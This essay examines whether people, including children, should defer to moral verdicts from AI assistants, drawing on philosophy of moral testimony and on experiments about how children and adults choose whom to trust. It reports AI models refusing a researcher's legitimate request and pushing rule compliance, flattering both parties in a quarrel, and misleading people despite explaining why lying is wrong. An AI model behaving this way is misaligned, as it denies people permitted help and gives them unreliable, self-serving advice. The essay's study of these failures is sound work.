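Sliwa compares moral deference with deference on other matters and finds no difference. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, instead asks whether there is any good objection to deferring at all. In his main example, a poor cousin needs somewhere to stay while in town for a job interview. Sreenivasan shares a tiny flat with a baby. He could offer the floor, pay for a modest hotel, or find a friend with a spare couch, and he has no idea whether generosity requires the hotel. He asks Gina, whom he knows to be a reliable judge of generosity. She says that the hotel would be excessive and that the friend's couch is fine. He believes her, although he still can't see why she is right.

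Sreenivasan agrees that it would be better to understand. But if he can't, however hard he tries, his other options are to guess or do nothing, and neither would give him any understanding. The value of understanding therefore gives him no reason to prefer them to believing Gina. This is a stronger claim than saying that understanding is outweighed, because on his view its value doesn't count against believing her at all in this case.

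If someone who defers could and should have worked out the answer himself, Sreenivasan says that his mistake is the failure to think, and that he would have made the same mistake by tossing a coin. So the objection isn't to deference itself. The argument is neat but less reassuring for designers of assistants, because many people who can work out an answer are tempted to ask for it instead, and hardly any are tempted to toss a coin.

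Sreenivasan states two conditions for deferring to someone's moral judgment. The adviser must be a more reliable judge of the kind of question at hand than the person deferring, and that person must know this. The adviser doesn't have to be a moral genius, because even if all adults could in principle work out the same moral truths, some have learned more than others so far. Sreenivasan adds that it is much easier to be reliable about one virtue than about what is right overall. An adviser can be good at judging generosity but bad at judging loyalty, or at settling conflicts between the two. Her advice still improves the decision, though the person deferring has to use his own judgment for the rest.

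An assistant can give incomplete verdicts like Gina's. "You would be breaking your word" is a limited moral verdict that leaves the user to decide whether anything in her situation justifies breaking it.

### What refusing to defer costs other people

Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that we are sometimes required to defer to a moral expert. His argument starts with the people a bad decision would affect. Other things being equal, we ought to minimise our risk of acting wrongly, and following an expert who is more likely to be right than we are reduces that risk.

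Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a user faces 100 decisions and wrongs somebody each time she decides incorrectly. She would get 70 right by herself, and her adviser would get 90 right. She would wrong people 30 times if she always followed her own judgment, but only 10 times if she always deferred. It would be hard to justify the 20 extra wrongs to the people affected by saying that she wanted to think for herself.

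Deferring to the adviser can help her only when they disagree. If every decision has two options and her mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's, they will disagree 34 times. The adviser will be right in 27 of these cases and she will be right in the other seven. So in about one disagreement in five she would have done better to keep her own view, but she has no way of knowing which ones.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If one of the adviser's ten mistakes ruins somebody's life, while the user's 30 are all minor slights, she shouldn't always defer. The calculation also assumes that the adviser is equally good at everything. Suppose that it is right 90% of the time when it has all the relevant facts but only 60% of the time when it has heard one side of a quarrel, and that half of her decisions are of each kind. She would get 70 right alone and 75 by always deferring.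 Deferring only when the adviser has the facts would give her 80, which doubles her gain.

Enoch's own example, which Dowding quotes, suggests one way she could know. Whenever a war breaks out, the narrator at first thinks his country is in the right, then feels ashamed of that view a few weeks later. His colleague Alon criticises each war from the first day, and the narrator always ends up agreeing with him. Now there is a new war, and the narrator has the deciding vote on funding it. He again thinks the war is justified, and Alon again says it isn't. Alon has no facts that the narrator lacks, but Enoch thinks the narrator should vote as Alon says.

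Dowding agrees about the vote but not about the reason. On his reading, the narrator follows Alon because he expects to agree with him once he has calmed down, not because Alon has superior moral knowledge. The narrator remains the judge of what is right, and Alon contributes only his calm. This may be the correct description, but the distinction makes no difference to the people the war would kill. If someone reliably reaches your eventual conclusions before you do, you have the same reason to follow him whether you credit his calm or his moral knowledge.

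Dowding's reading does show that the narrator can check Alon's record only because he reaches his later views independently. If he had spent those weeks listening to Alon's arguments, his agreement might show only that Alon is persuasive. The same problem arises when a user discusses a decision with an assistant for two weeks and then concludes that the assistant was right.

Some philosophers think that Enoch and Sreenivasan ask for too much evidence. People take directions from strangers without checking their record. Howell points out that if we could learn only from sources we already knew to be reliable, we would need another source to establish that, and could never start. Erich Matthew Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, applies this to a version of Peter's case. Jimmy sits on a hiring committee and can't pick up the sexist cues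 that his female colleagues notice. On this view, when they tell him that an applicant is sexist, he has some justification for believing it, even without separate proof that they are good judges. This is plausible when there is no reason to doubt the speaker, but it helps less with AI systems, because researchers have found several reasons to doubt them.

### Testimony as a reason to look again

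A user can also give a verdict some weight without adopting it. In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore the view that moral testimony is never a good basis for a new moral judgment but can be a good reason to revise one you already have. Suppose you work out that your share of a restaurant bill is £17.88, and nine other diners, all as good at arithmetic as you, get £17.99. Their answer suggests that you made a mistake. Likewise, if someone who knows the same facts disagrees with you on a moral question, that may be evidence that you have reasoned badly, and you may have to lower your confidence or suspend judgment.

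Lee and colleagues argue that pessimists can accept this. If the trouble with deference is that it gives you a belief you don't understand, or one without the right feelings, then becoming less sure of an existing belief is harmless, since you acquire no new one. They think checking whether your own judgment is working properly is close to a model of autonomous thinking, even though autonomy looks like a bigger obstacle.

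The proposal fits the laptop user well if she arrives with a view. Say she is 80% sure that selling online would be fine, and the assistant disagrees. She needn't conclude that selling online is wrong, but if her confidence falls to 50%, she has a practical reason to keep the agreement, because keeping it is certainly permissible and breaking it has an even chance of wronging her uncle. The assistant's verdict can therefore lead her to let her uncle have the laptop even if she forms no new moral judgment. This makes the distinction between revising a judgment and adopting one more useful for prompting her to go back over her reasons than for limiting the assistant's influence. The distinction doesn't help a user who arrives with no view.

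Lee and colleagues also mention that extra opinions count for little unless they are independent. Five conversations with the same model don't provide five independent opinions, and two models trained on much the same text may not provide two.

It may be worth acting on a moral verdict today but not worth believing it for years on someone's word. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen agrees with Enoch that refusing to defer can be reckless, but thinks that keeping a moral belief on trust is generally worse than forming it that way. If you tell him how far Arctic foxes range, he can cite you as his source for the next 20 years, but something has gone wrong if your word is still his only reason, 20 years on, for believing that hunting them to extinction would be wrong. Knutzen adds that when nothing is urgent, a person can wait and think. The laptop user, who must answer a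 buyer tonight, may reasonably take a verdict now and work out the reasons at the weekend. Convincing cases for deference mostly involve a single decision, with time afterwards to reconsider it.

### Which questions an assistant can answer with a verdict

Howell's distinction between deferring about facts, about how one's own values apply, and about which values to hold can also roughly sort users' questions. He adds a complication to the second kind of deference. Suppose you ask your priest whether to lie to your parents when they ask if they were good parents. You believe in honesty and in honouring your father and mother, and you want to know which should take priority. The priest then acts as a sort of "moral calculator" for your values, but you may not know which of them he used, or whether he used them at all. Howell finds deference more troubling the less the person knows about where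 the judgment came from.

Few users state their values before asking an AI assistant for a moral verdict, so the model has to supply some. When the verdict is confident, users usually can't tell from it whose values it reflects.

| What the user takes on trust | Example of a question | How safely an assistant can give a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "Is it wrong to give a food bank tins past their best-before date?" | Safely, if it can find out whether the tins are still good and whether the food bank accepts them |
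| How values she has stated apply | "I want to be honest with my parents but not hurt them. Should I tell them they weren't good parents?" | Fairly safely, if it says that the verdict follows from what she told it |
| How values apply, when she has stated none | "Should I report a colleague who pads his expenses?" | Only if it names the values it has assumed |
| Which values to hold, where nearly everyone agrees | "Is it all right to torment a cat for fun?" | Safely; the answer is no |
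| Which values to hold, where thoughtful people disagree | "Is abortion wrong?" | Rarely; it can explain the positions and what divides them |

The last two rows differ because the question that most troubles Howell isn't always the one an adviser is most likely to get wrong. Someone who has to ask about the cat has poor moral judgment, but any decent adviser will give him the right answer, and the cat's welfare depends on his hearing it. On abortion, Sliwa's point about controversy applies. She imagines that you have bought a painting as a Monet and learn that distinguished experts have argued for years over whether it is genuine. You can't settle the matter by believing whichever expert you happen to ask, since another would have told you the opposite, and the same is true of asking an AI model about abortion.

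Users can't always rely on an assistant for facts either. In the laptop case, the decisive fact might be whether the uncle has already given away his old computer, which the assistant can't look up.

### How well AI systems judge

It is hard to show that an assistant is a better moral judge than its user, because there is no agreed set of correct answers to check them against. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 scored them against some reference standard, often the judgments of ordinary people. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, regardless of whether it matched the reference. Three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information before judging, which is the ability that matters most when an assistant hears one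 side of a story.

Matching the majority perfectly doesn't show that a model judges better than the majority, but the model may still judge better than the person asking. The user stands to gain $100 from the laptop and strangers have no stake in it, so an assistant that only reproduced the strangers' verdict would remove a source of error. Much of the case for taking an assistant's verdict in everyday conflicts is therefore that the assistant has no stake in them.

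In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. This is good evidence that people like such advice but weak evidence that the advice is right, because readers who could reliably tell good moral advice from bad would have less need for it. Fluency and a sympathetic tone can also raise all four ratings.

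Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to score the reasoning as well as the verdict. They gave six models and a group of ordinary people short moral scenarios and asked which features matter morally, how much each one matters, why it matters, what follows overall, and what else one would need to know. About 590 members of the public then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each point.

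In a first experiment with 12 scenarios taken from published research, no model did significantly worse than people on any point, and four of the six did better at picking out what mattered. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios from unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words and left the important details among irrelevant ones. On these, three of the models did worse than people at picking out what mattered, and the other three did about as well.

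These differences are smaller than the word "significantly" suggests. The statistical estimates imply that raters preferred GPT-4o's list of relevant features to the human one about 58% of the time in the first experiment, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 41% of the time in the second. The human answers also weren't typical, because the researchers picked the best of several for each scenario. Raters agreed only moderately. On average, 72% sided with the majority in the first experiment, but with around ten raters per comparison, random choices would produce a figure slightly above 60%.

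The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers, but the raters didn't prefer these to ordinary people's answers on any of the points. Philosophers may be no better at everyday moral problems. Or perhaps the raters couldn't recognise better reasoning, in which case we can also learn less from their preferences among the models.

Still, the reversal between the experiments matters for Howell's suggestion that you could check an adviser on questions you can judge yourself and then trust it on others. A good record on tidy scenarios didn't carry over to untidy ones. The researchers can't say how much of the drop came from the buried details and how much from the scenarios being new to the models, which may have seen the published ones in training. A user's account of a family quarrel would also be both untidy and new to the model.

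Every model in that study dates from 2024 or early 2025, and better ones have since replaced them all. In his 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar, a member of the same research group, says current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He says the best models, with reasoning mode switched on, will almost certainly give a more sensible answer to a dilemma than most people would. This is an expert's overall impression of how well models recognise and weigh reasons, and they could still have particular biases. But his assessment makes it unwise to cite the older failures as if they described what users get today.

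### Biases that matter for advice

Verdicts that are good on average can still include mistakes that all go the same way. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared earlier models with people on moral dilemmas, including everyday ones adapted from Reddit. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip with the wording. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when the laptop user asks whether she should keep the agreement and when she asks whether she should break it. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and traced both biases to that training.

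This is worse for deference than ordinary unreliability. A user whose adviser is wrong one time in ten can still gain by following it, as in the invented example. But if the verdict depends on how she happened to phrase the question, following it means basing her decision on her own phrasing. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that blame changed when they altered the instructions, which is a similar problem, except that the developer controls the wording instead of the user.

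Sycophancy threatens the assistant's chief advantage. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave models both sides of the same moral conflict, each told by the person concerned. In 48% of cases the models told both people that they were not in the wrong. These were also earlier models, so the figure doesn't measure current ones. If the adviser who is right 90 times in 100 half the time just endorses whatever the user thinks, it is right only 80 times, and half the benefit of deferring to it is gone. If it always endorses her view, it is right 70 times, exactly as often as she is, and she comes away more confident. It also gives her no reason to look again, because it never disagrees.

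A user can run the same check herself by describing the quarrel again as the uncle would. If the assistant takes his side when he seems to be the one asking, its verdict was no use to her. Experiments with adults have tested whether people notice bad advice without such a check.

Lazar reports a different bias in newer models. Developers train models to follow rules, and he and his colleagues argue that this training also leads the models to push users to comply with rules, even absurd, unjust or illegitimate ones. He saw something similar during early research for that work, just after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when he wanted help finding forum posts by people asking how to get round such rules. OpenAI's Codex flatly refused. Claude was reluctant, but it explained its concerns and was reassured when he answered them. So a tenant who asks whether it would be wrong to ignore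 a landlord's ban on overnight guests should be more suspicious of "you ought to follow the rules" than of advice about a promise to her uncle.

The evidence supports deferring to a current assistant on a fairly limited range of questions. The assistant is probably a better judge than many users when the conversation contains the relevant facts, thoughtful people broadly agree on the values, and the user has an interest in one answer, provided that it doesn't just side with her. The laptop question meets most of these conditions, though the main missing facts are the uncle's circumstances. A bitter dispute between siblings over their mother's care, told by one of them, meets almost none. The user must also be able to tell that the assistant is reliable, which is a harder condition to meet than reliability itself, because published scores mostly measure agreement or appeal and models change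 every few months.

### Advice with nobody behind it

Some philosophers would reject AI verdicts however accurate they became. In *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on Raimond Gaita to argue that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. When a friend who has nursed a dying parent tells you not to put your father in a home, you take her advice seriously because of what she has lived through and because she is prepared to answer for it. A machine can give the same advice, but it has no such life and can't answer for what it says.

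Lee and colleagues have a related worry about human advisers. They imagine Sally and Bertie, who are equally reliable about morality and both say that eating meat is wrong. Sally never eats meat, while Bertie eats only steak and invests in factory farming. Many people feel that Sally's opinion should count for more, and perhaps that Bertie's shouldn't count at all, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone shares this intuition. They tentatively suggest that the aim of moral inquiry is to get people to act rightly together, not just to agree, and that listening to Bertie does nothing to further that aim.

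An assistant is in some ways closer to Bertie than to Sally. Snoswell and colleagues say that a model's grasp of moral concepts doesn't predict whether its behaviour will conform to them. A model may explain well why lying is wrong and then mislead someone during a task.

The reply is that whether an adviser stands behind the advice matters only for some purposes. Bertie is, by stipulation, right as often as Sally. If he tells you that you are about to wrong someone, that person is in as much danger as if Sally had said it, and if you ignore him because you dislike his character, you leave that person at risk. The same is true of a warning from a machine. An adviser's backing matters even less when the adviser offers a reason. "He may have turned down other laptops because he had your word" is as good a reason from an assistant as from someone of excellent character, and the user can check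 it by calling her uncle.

Sparrow's objection is much stronger where the user wants more than a correct answer. Someone deciding whether to forgive her brother may want to hear from a person who has forgiven a brother, or who refused and regretted it. An assistant that writes as though it had been through this would be claiming an authority it doesn't have. An assistant also can't take over the user's responsibility. If the laptop goes to the stranger, the user still has to face her uncle. Dowding observes that governments which consult ethics commissions are still responsible for their decisions, and that we expect individuals to give their own reasons for what they do.

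## How children decide whom to believe about right and wrong

Even pessimists about moral deference usually make an exception for children. Whether this is safe depends on whom children believe, which psychologists have studied in experiments for more than 20 years. Most of the experiments are about the names of household objects, but some are about right and wrong.

### The two-informant experiment

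In the usual experiment, a child hears from two informants who disagree. In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) introduced three- and four-year-olds to one person who named familiar objects correctly and another who got them wrong. Both people then named objects the children had never seen. Children who had consistently identified the reliable or the unreliable person believed the reliable one about the new names.

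Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, varied how often each informant was right. They showed each child a film that went like this:

1. A man puts a brush on a table between two women in different coloured shirts and asks each of them what it is. One says "brush" and the other says "plate". The same thing happens with three more familiar objects, and the child says what she thinks each one is.
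2. The experimenter asks the child which woman wasn't very good at answering.
3. The child sees a picture of something unfamiliar, such as the flapper from a toilet cistern, and chooses which woman to ask about it.
4. The women give it different made-up names, "fep" and "riff", and the child says which she thinks is right.

The child has no other way of knowing the name, so her choice shows whom she trusts. When one woman had always been right and the other always wrong, three-year-olds accepted the accurate woman's names 67% of the time and four-year-olds 88%. Guessing would give 50%. When the more accurate woman had made one mistake in four and the other had always been wrong, four-year-olds still chose the more accurate woman's names 80% of the time, but three-year-olds did so only 50% of the time. Three-year-olds seem to distrust anyone who makes a single mistake. Each age group had only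 20 children, so the percentages are rough.

The four-year-olds might have been counting mistakes, or they might have trusted people who were always right and distrusted people who were always wrong. In a second experiment, neither woman was always right or always wrong, as one was right three times in four and the other once in four. Four-year-olds still tended to believe the more accurate woman, although they showed no preference for her when choosing whom to ask.

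Children don't seem to need much insight into other people's minds to keep track of who makes mistakes. In the first experiment, the researchers also showed the children a crayon box with candles in it and asked what somebody who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. Eighteen children got every question of this kind wrong, yet they still favoured an informant who had made no mistakes over one who had made several.

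Corriveau and colleagues report that three- and four-year-olds still show a preference for accurate people the next day, and even the next week. Another paper by Corriveau and colleagues describes how preschoolers start out favouring a familiar person over a stranger and an adult over a child, but switch if the person they favoured turns out to be less accurate.

The same paper points out that this strategy works only for claims a child can check. She can recognize a brush, and she probably knows that hitting hurts. But if someone tells her it's fair to leave a friend out of a game because he was late, she may have nothing to check it against.

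### Choosing between a kind adviser and a clever one

*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) pooled 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds and found that they tended to believe people who knew more and people with attractive social traits. Both effects were medium to large. In experiments where the better-informed person was the less appealing one, children aged four to six consistently preferred the person who knew more, while three-year-olds showed no such preference.

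An earlier review, *Children's Selective Trust* (Tong, Wang and Li, 2019), found that the median effect of an informant's accuracy on which claims children accepted was 0.61 standard deviations at age three and 0.96 at age four. When social traits interfered, the median effect was −0.17, so accurate informants had no advantage. The 2020 analysis suggests that older preschoolers do better than that last figure implies.

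A person's kindness doesn't show whether they know the name of an object, but it might be evidence of good judgment on a moral question. Danovitch and Keil (2007), in *Choosing between hearts and minds*, asked children to choose one of two men as an adviser. One always helps others, gives his ice cream to a friend who has dropped his own, and rescues a cat from a tree, but he doesn't read much and did badly at school. The other knows a great deal but doesn't care about people's feelings. He tells the friend how fast ice cream melts, and he can identify the cat and the tree but leaves the cat where it is.

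The children then heard six moral dilemmas and six practical or scientific ones. In one moral dilemma, Jessica has invited Tiffany to play on Saturday, then finds out that the carnival, which Tiffany isn't allowed to go to, is on the same day. In one scientific dilemma, Molly wants to build a tall tower of blocks that won't fall down. Who should each girl ask?

Sixteen children from each of three school grades took part, with average ages just under six, eight and ten. The youngest picked the clever man for scientific problems more often than chance, but had no clear preference on moral problems. The eight-year-olds chose the kind man for moral problems more often than not, and the ten-year-olds easily told the two kinds of adviser apart. When the researchers asked a new group whom the character should watch rather than ask, the youngest children did no better than chance on either kind of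 problem.

A third experiment helps explain the younger children's answers. When asked what someone needs to solve a problem, they said that being caring and fair mattered for moral problems, but they also thought these qualities mattered more than cleverness for building a rocket. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a similar tendency in young children to expect nice people to be smart and knowledgeable people to be nice. Yet when two people are plainly good at different things, even three-year-olds can choose the right one, asking the person who is good at naming toys what a toy is called and taking a broken toy to the person who is good at fixing them.

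The older children in Danovitch and Keil's study gave the same answers as adults, but their choice was easy because the clever man was callous and clearly the wrong person to ask about Jessica's promise. It would be harder to choose between a kind man who tells people what they want to hear and a blunt one who is usually right, and that is closer to the problem an AI assistant poses. The models that told both people in a quarrel that they weren't in the wrong were nice to each of them. A ten-year-old who has learned to take moral questions to the nicest person available might well take hers to such a model.

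### When an adult says that harm is good

Psychologists know much less about how testimony affects children's moral beliefs than about how it affects their factual ones. Li (2022) makes this point in *Trust and Skepticism*, citing a 2018 review by Harris, Koenig, Corriveau and Jaswal. One reason is that the leading theories of moral development give testimony a small role. According to Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana, even preschoolers understand that hitting and stealing are wrong regardless of how the adult in charge reacts. Children work this out largely from seeing and feeling the distress such acts cause.

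Some evidence supports this when the harm is familiar. Kim and colleagues (2016), whose experiment Li describes, had American preschoolers watch other children raise their hands to say that hitting was good. Only 20% of the preschoolers went along with them on even one of four trials. But the experiment tested the influence of other children, not adults, and every preschooler knows what hitting is.

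Children are much easier to sway when they don't know what the act is. Han and Harris asked 124 children aged three to five about made-up wrongs (*The Role of Adult Testimony in Children's Moral Decision Making*, 2017). The children judged them correctly by themselves, but adults who said the opposite influenced them at every age. Li then tested 379 children of the same ages in the United States and China, with 180 adults for comparison, to see what kind of explanation sways children most.

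In one of Li's stories, Devon "mibbed" Casey, and Casey got very upset and cried. Nobody explains what mibbing is. Children then watch a video of a woman talking about the story. She tells some of them that mibbing was good "because I get to decide whether mibbing was good", and others that it was good because Devon could play with the new toy afterwards. A third group only hears her repeat facts from the story. Children in this third group called acts like mibbing bad 88% of the time, compared with 57% for those who heard the appeal to authority and 48% for those who heard the appeal to consequences. Adults called the acts bad at least 94% of the time whatever they heard.

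A child might reasonably think that the woman knows something about mibbing that the child doesn't. Perhaps it is like an injection, which makes children cry but is good for them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the adults didn't know what mibbing was either, and the woman hardly changed their minds. Also, the benefit she mentions goes to Devon, not Casey, so the children who accepted her explanation accepted a poor excuse.

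Li also had the children rate each act from 0 (very good) to 3 (very bad). The average ratings show how the two explanations compare at each age.

| Age and country | No moral claim | "I get to decide" | "Devon could play with the new toy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, United States | 1.95 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 3, China | 1.94 | 1.19 | 0.85 |
| 4, United States | 2.03 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| 4, China | 2.49 | 1.44 | 1.54 |
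| 5, United States | 2.38 | 2.02 | 1.78 |
| 5, China | 2.49 | 2.28 | 1.75 |

Both explanations swayed three-year-olds. By five, the appeal to authority had lost most of its effect, but the appeal to consequences still worked fairly well. Li concludes that authority no longer swayed American five-year-olds, because their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the group that heard no moral claim. That conclusion is too strong, because authority lowered the American five-year-olds' average by 0.36, which is more than the statistically significant drop of 0.21 among Chinese five-year-olds. A safer conclusion is that in both countries five-year-olds resisted "because I say so" better than three-year-olds did.

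This suggests that giving reasons doesn't always make a verdict safe. Pessimists prefer reasons to bare verdicts partly because adults can reject a bad reason. Many five-year-olds can't yet do this reliably, and a bad reason may persuade them when a bare command would not.

Testimony can also make children condemn something harmless. In experiments by Rottman and colleagues (2017), seven-year-olds heard about aliens who painted their faces white or covered their heads with sticks. After an adult told the children that these acts hurt others, they could come to see the acts as wrong.

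Rottman and colleagues (2020) tried to change children's views about fair sharing. Stories about beavers dividing wood made no difference, but a short, direct statement from an adult had a large effect. In a later study, both statements and storybooks worked if they described a situation like the one the children would face, and the change lasted several weeks. Appeals to reasons and appeals to emotions worked equally well.

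Even a sensible rule can make children less flexible if an adult hands it down. In *Adult instruction limits children's flexibility in moral decision making* (Hardecker, Buryn-Weitzel and Tomasello, 2019), pairs of five-year-olds played a game together and shared what they won. An adult told some pairs to share equally, other pairs agreed on that rule between themselves, and others shared equally without any rule. Each child then played with a new partner. The researchers worry that an instruction can become unhelpful once circumstances change.

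### Why children may defer

Li objects that philosophers who allow children to defer don't explain why deferring is more acceptable for children than for adults, and suggests that it can be a first step towards understanding. Suppose a girl knows that she should be fair but doesn't see that it's unfair to keep the fun toy and give her sister the boring one. Her parents tell her that it is, and she believes them without quite seeing why. After many corrections like this, she begins to notice unfairness for herself. This fits Hills's comparison between moral understanding and know-how, since learners often have to do as they're told before they can see the point.

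The explanation is plausible, and the experiments confirm that young children rely heavily on what adults tell them. But the experiments don't show that a child *must* defer to become a moral agent, because children also learn by arguing with one another. In a 1982 study by Damon and Killen that Li describes, five- to nine-year-olds who debated with other children about how much to share showed a modest improvement in moral reasoning two months later as a result. Li and Tomasello (2022) found children shifting towards more equitable decisions, and see support for Jean Piaget's view that social interaction drives moral development. Other children may be especially useful because they are easier to contradict. When Mammen and colleagues (2019) gave four- and six-year-olds a conflict between keeping a promise and helping someone, the children challenged their mothers less than they challenged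 other children.

Li's explanation also depends on what parents do after the first correction. They see the next quarrel over a toy and can tell whether the child learned the lesson or took it too far. A month later, they can explain the exception. When an assistant tells a child in one conversation that she was unfair, she defers to it, but it may never see how she applies the lesson. So the case for letting children defer to their parents only partly applies to an assistant, even one with equally good judgment.

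Children may not share adults' sense that it is odd to defer to others on moral questions. In a second study, Li showed 261 children aged four to six two speakers who both knew that it was bad for Johnny to shove Brian. One knew because "I thought about it to myself", the other because "someone told me". American children treated these as equally good reasons. Chinese children preferred the speaker who had thought for herself, but just as much when the question was what was inside a container. Only the adults, in both countries, were wary of relying on someone's word for moral judgments in particular.

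Fileva would expect this, because if the presumption against moral deference is a social practice, children have to learn it like any other. But pessimists like Hills can explain it too, since children who have little moral understanding may not yet notice when it is missing. The Chinese children's answers are also a reason for caution, because in earlier work by Li, Harris and Koenig, Chinese children were more likely than American children to give in to an adult who called a hurtful act good. Children can admire independent thinking and still do less of it, so asking them whether they think for themselves would be a poor test of whether they do.

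### Robots and voice assistants

Children can judge a person by how kind she is and how often she has been right, but what they look for in a machine is less obvious. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed six- to nine-year-olds pictures of robots that differed only in colour and told them what each one could do. A "Mind" robot could remember things and make choices. A "Heart" robot could feel happy or sad and knew "what's nice and what's mean". A "Body" robot could get hungry, tired or sick.

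When the robots gave different names for an unfamiliar object, children aged about seven and a half and older favoured the Mind robot over the Heart robot. Other children heard that the robots had donated stickers, toys and cookies for children who had none, and chose which robot's donations to copy. They showed no preference between Mind and Heart at any age, even though children in the first study had rated the Heart robot the nicest.

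This result is only weak evidence that children ignore a machine's moral qualities. The children never heard how much any robot had given, so they couldn't tell which had been generous. They were also picking an amount to copy, which isn't the same as asking what they should do. The result therefore doesn't clearly conflict with Danovitch and Keil's finding that older children take moral problems to the kind man.

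The way adults describe a machine affects how much children want to learn from it. On a scale from 0 to 3, children rated their wish to learn from a robot described as having thoughts and feelings at 2.25, compared with 1.27 for an identical robot described as having none. A company that introduces its assistant to children as a friend who understands them is therefore likely to affect how much they trust it, regardless of how good the assistant's judgment is.

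Younger children seem to hold machines to a stricter standard than people. *Living in a digital ecology* reports an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds trusted voice assistants and robots that had been accurate and distrusted those that hadn't, but generally trusted humans even after mistakes. That is reassuring where a child can catch the machine's mistakes, but it could also mislead her. If a voice assistant is always right about dinosaurs, she will trust it a great deal, and she may not realise that its accuracy about dinosaurs is little evidence of good judgment about promises.

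### Answering a five-year-old, a ten-year-old and a teenager

Neither study had children ask a machine what they ought to do, so any advice about how an assistant should answer them is inferred from experiments on other questions. Jessica's dilemma is a good test case for that advice because it is a child's version of the laptop problem.

If Jessica is five, the assistant should probably give her a verdict with one short reason about Tiffany: "You should play with Tiffany, because you invited her and she's looking forward to it." It could add that her parents may know whether the carnival is on another day too. The experiments show that a brief, direct statement can change what a child this age believes, and that she may accept a bad reason as readily as a good one, so she probably can't be relied on to catch the assistant's mistakes. The developer should therefore limit such verdicts to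 questions on which nearly all parents would agree, and have the assistant send her to a trusted adult for the rest.

There is no evidence that the reason will help a five-year-old judge the next case. Rottman and colleagues found that reasons worked no better than appeals to emotion. But a reason about Tiffany's feelings gives Jessica something she can use to decide what to do if circumstances change, such as if Tiffany is ill on Saturday. Work by Hardecker and colleagues suggests that a bare instruction might not.

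The mibbing experiments also support a stricter rule. If a young child describes an action that she doesn't understand and that made someone cry, the assistant shouldn't tell her it was fine, even if she says a grown-up approved. It should ask her in simple words what happened and encourage her to tell another adult she trusts, especially if she was the one who cried.

A ten-year-old can do more of the reasoning herself. The assistant might first ask her what Tiffany is expecting, then say what it thinks and why. Children this age already distinguish moral advisers from scientific ones, but mainly by how kind they are, and an assistant can sound kind to everybody. It should therefore tell her that it has heard only her side and can't know how Tiffany feels. It could also suggest that she talk it over with a friend, who will probably be easier for her to argue with.

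The assistant doesn't need to pretend that hard questions are easy. In *Seeing Gray in a World of Black and White*, Li and Kushnir (2025) report that children aged five to eight appreciate people who approach moral dilemmas with humility. So the assistant can reasonably tell a ten-year-old, and perhaps a younger child, "this one is hard, because you'd be letting somebody down either way" when that is true. It isn't true of Jessica's promise, because the only reason to break it is that the carnival would be more fun.

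None of these experiments included teenagers, so the findings apply to them less directly. Somewhere between six and adulthood, people start to think that "someone told me" is a poor reason for a moral belief, but Li's study doesn't show when. A 15-year-old who has promised to help a friend revise and is then offered a concert ticket can presumably follow the argument that her friend is relying on her, and she will soon be among the adults whom Fileva expects to contribute arguments of their own. It makes sense for an assistant to ask for her view before giving one, and to challenge her reasons as it would an adult's. If she then asks for a verdict, the assistant should give one, because her friend still needs to prepare for the exam. If somebody is in danger, the assistant should skip the questions, say plainly what she needs to do, and urge her to involve an adult.

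An assistant may not know how old the user is. Spelling is a poor guide to age, and several family members may share one account. When the assistant can't tell, it would be safer to give a short answer and a reason first, and then ask what the user thinks. A five-year-old who gets only a question may do the wrong thing, which is worse than a teenager losing a little practice at reasoning.

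## How adults respond to moral advice from AI

Unlike the children in Li's study, adults are warier of taking someone's word about right and wrong than about other things. Andow (2020), in *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, confirmed that people think differently about moral and descriptive testimony. Brick (2024) ran two studies to test whether this is because people value being authentic, an explanation close to Mogensen's. But someone can disapprove of deference and still defer when an assistant tells her what to do. To find out whether adults' trust in AI advice is calibrated, researchers have to give people advice of varying quality and measure its effect on their judgments.

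People also say that they trust AI advisers less than human ones. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save more, such as whether to redirect poisonous gas from a room with six patients into a room with one soldier. An adviser then recommended for or against the sacrifice. Participants trusted an AI adviser less than a human who gave the same recommendation for the same reason. They were also less willing to trust it on other issues and more inclined to blame someone who followed its advice.

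Agreeing with an adviser's answer also raised people's expectations of agreeing again more when the adviser was human than when it was an AI. They seemed to think that a good answer from an AI was more likely to be a fluke. That suspicion is reasonable because an AI's verdicts can change with the wording of the question, but it protects people only if they also give the AI's advice less weight.

### Labels and track records

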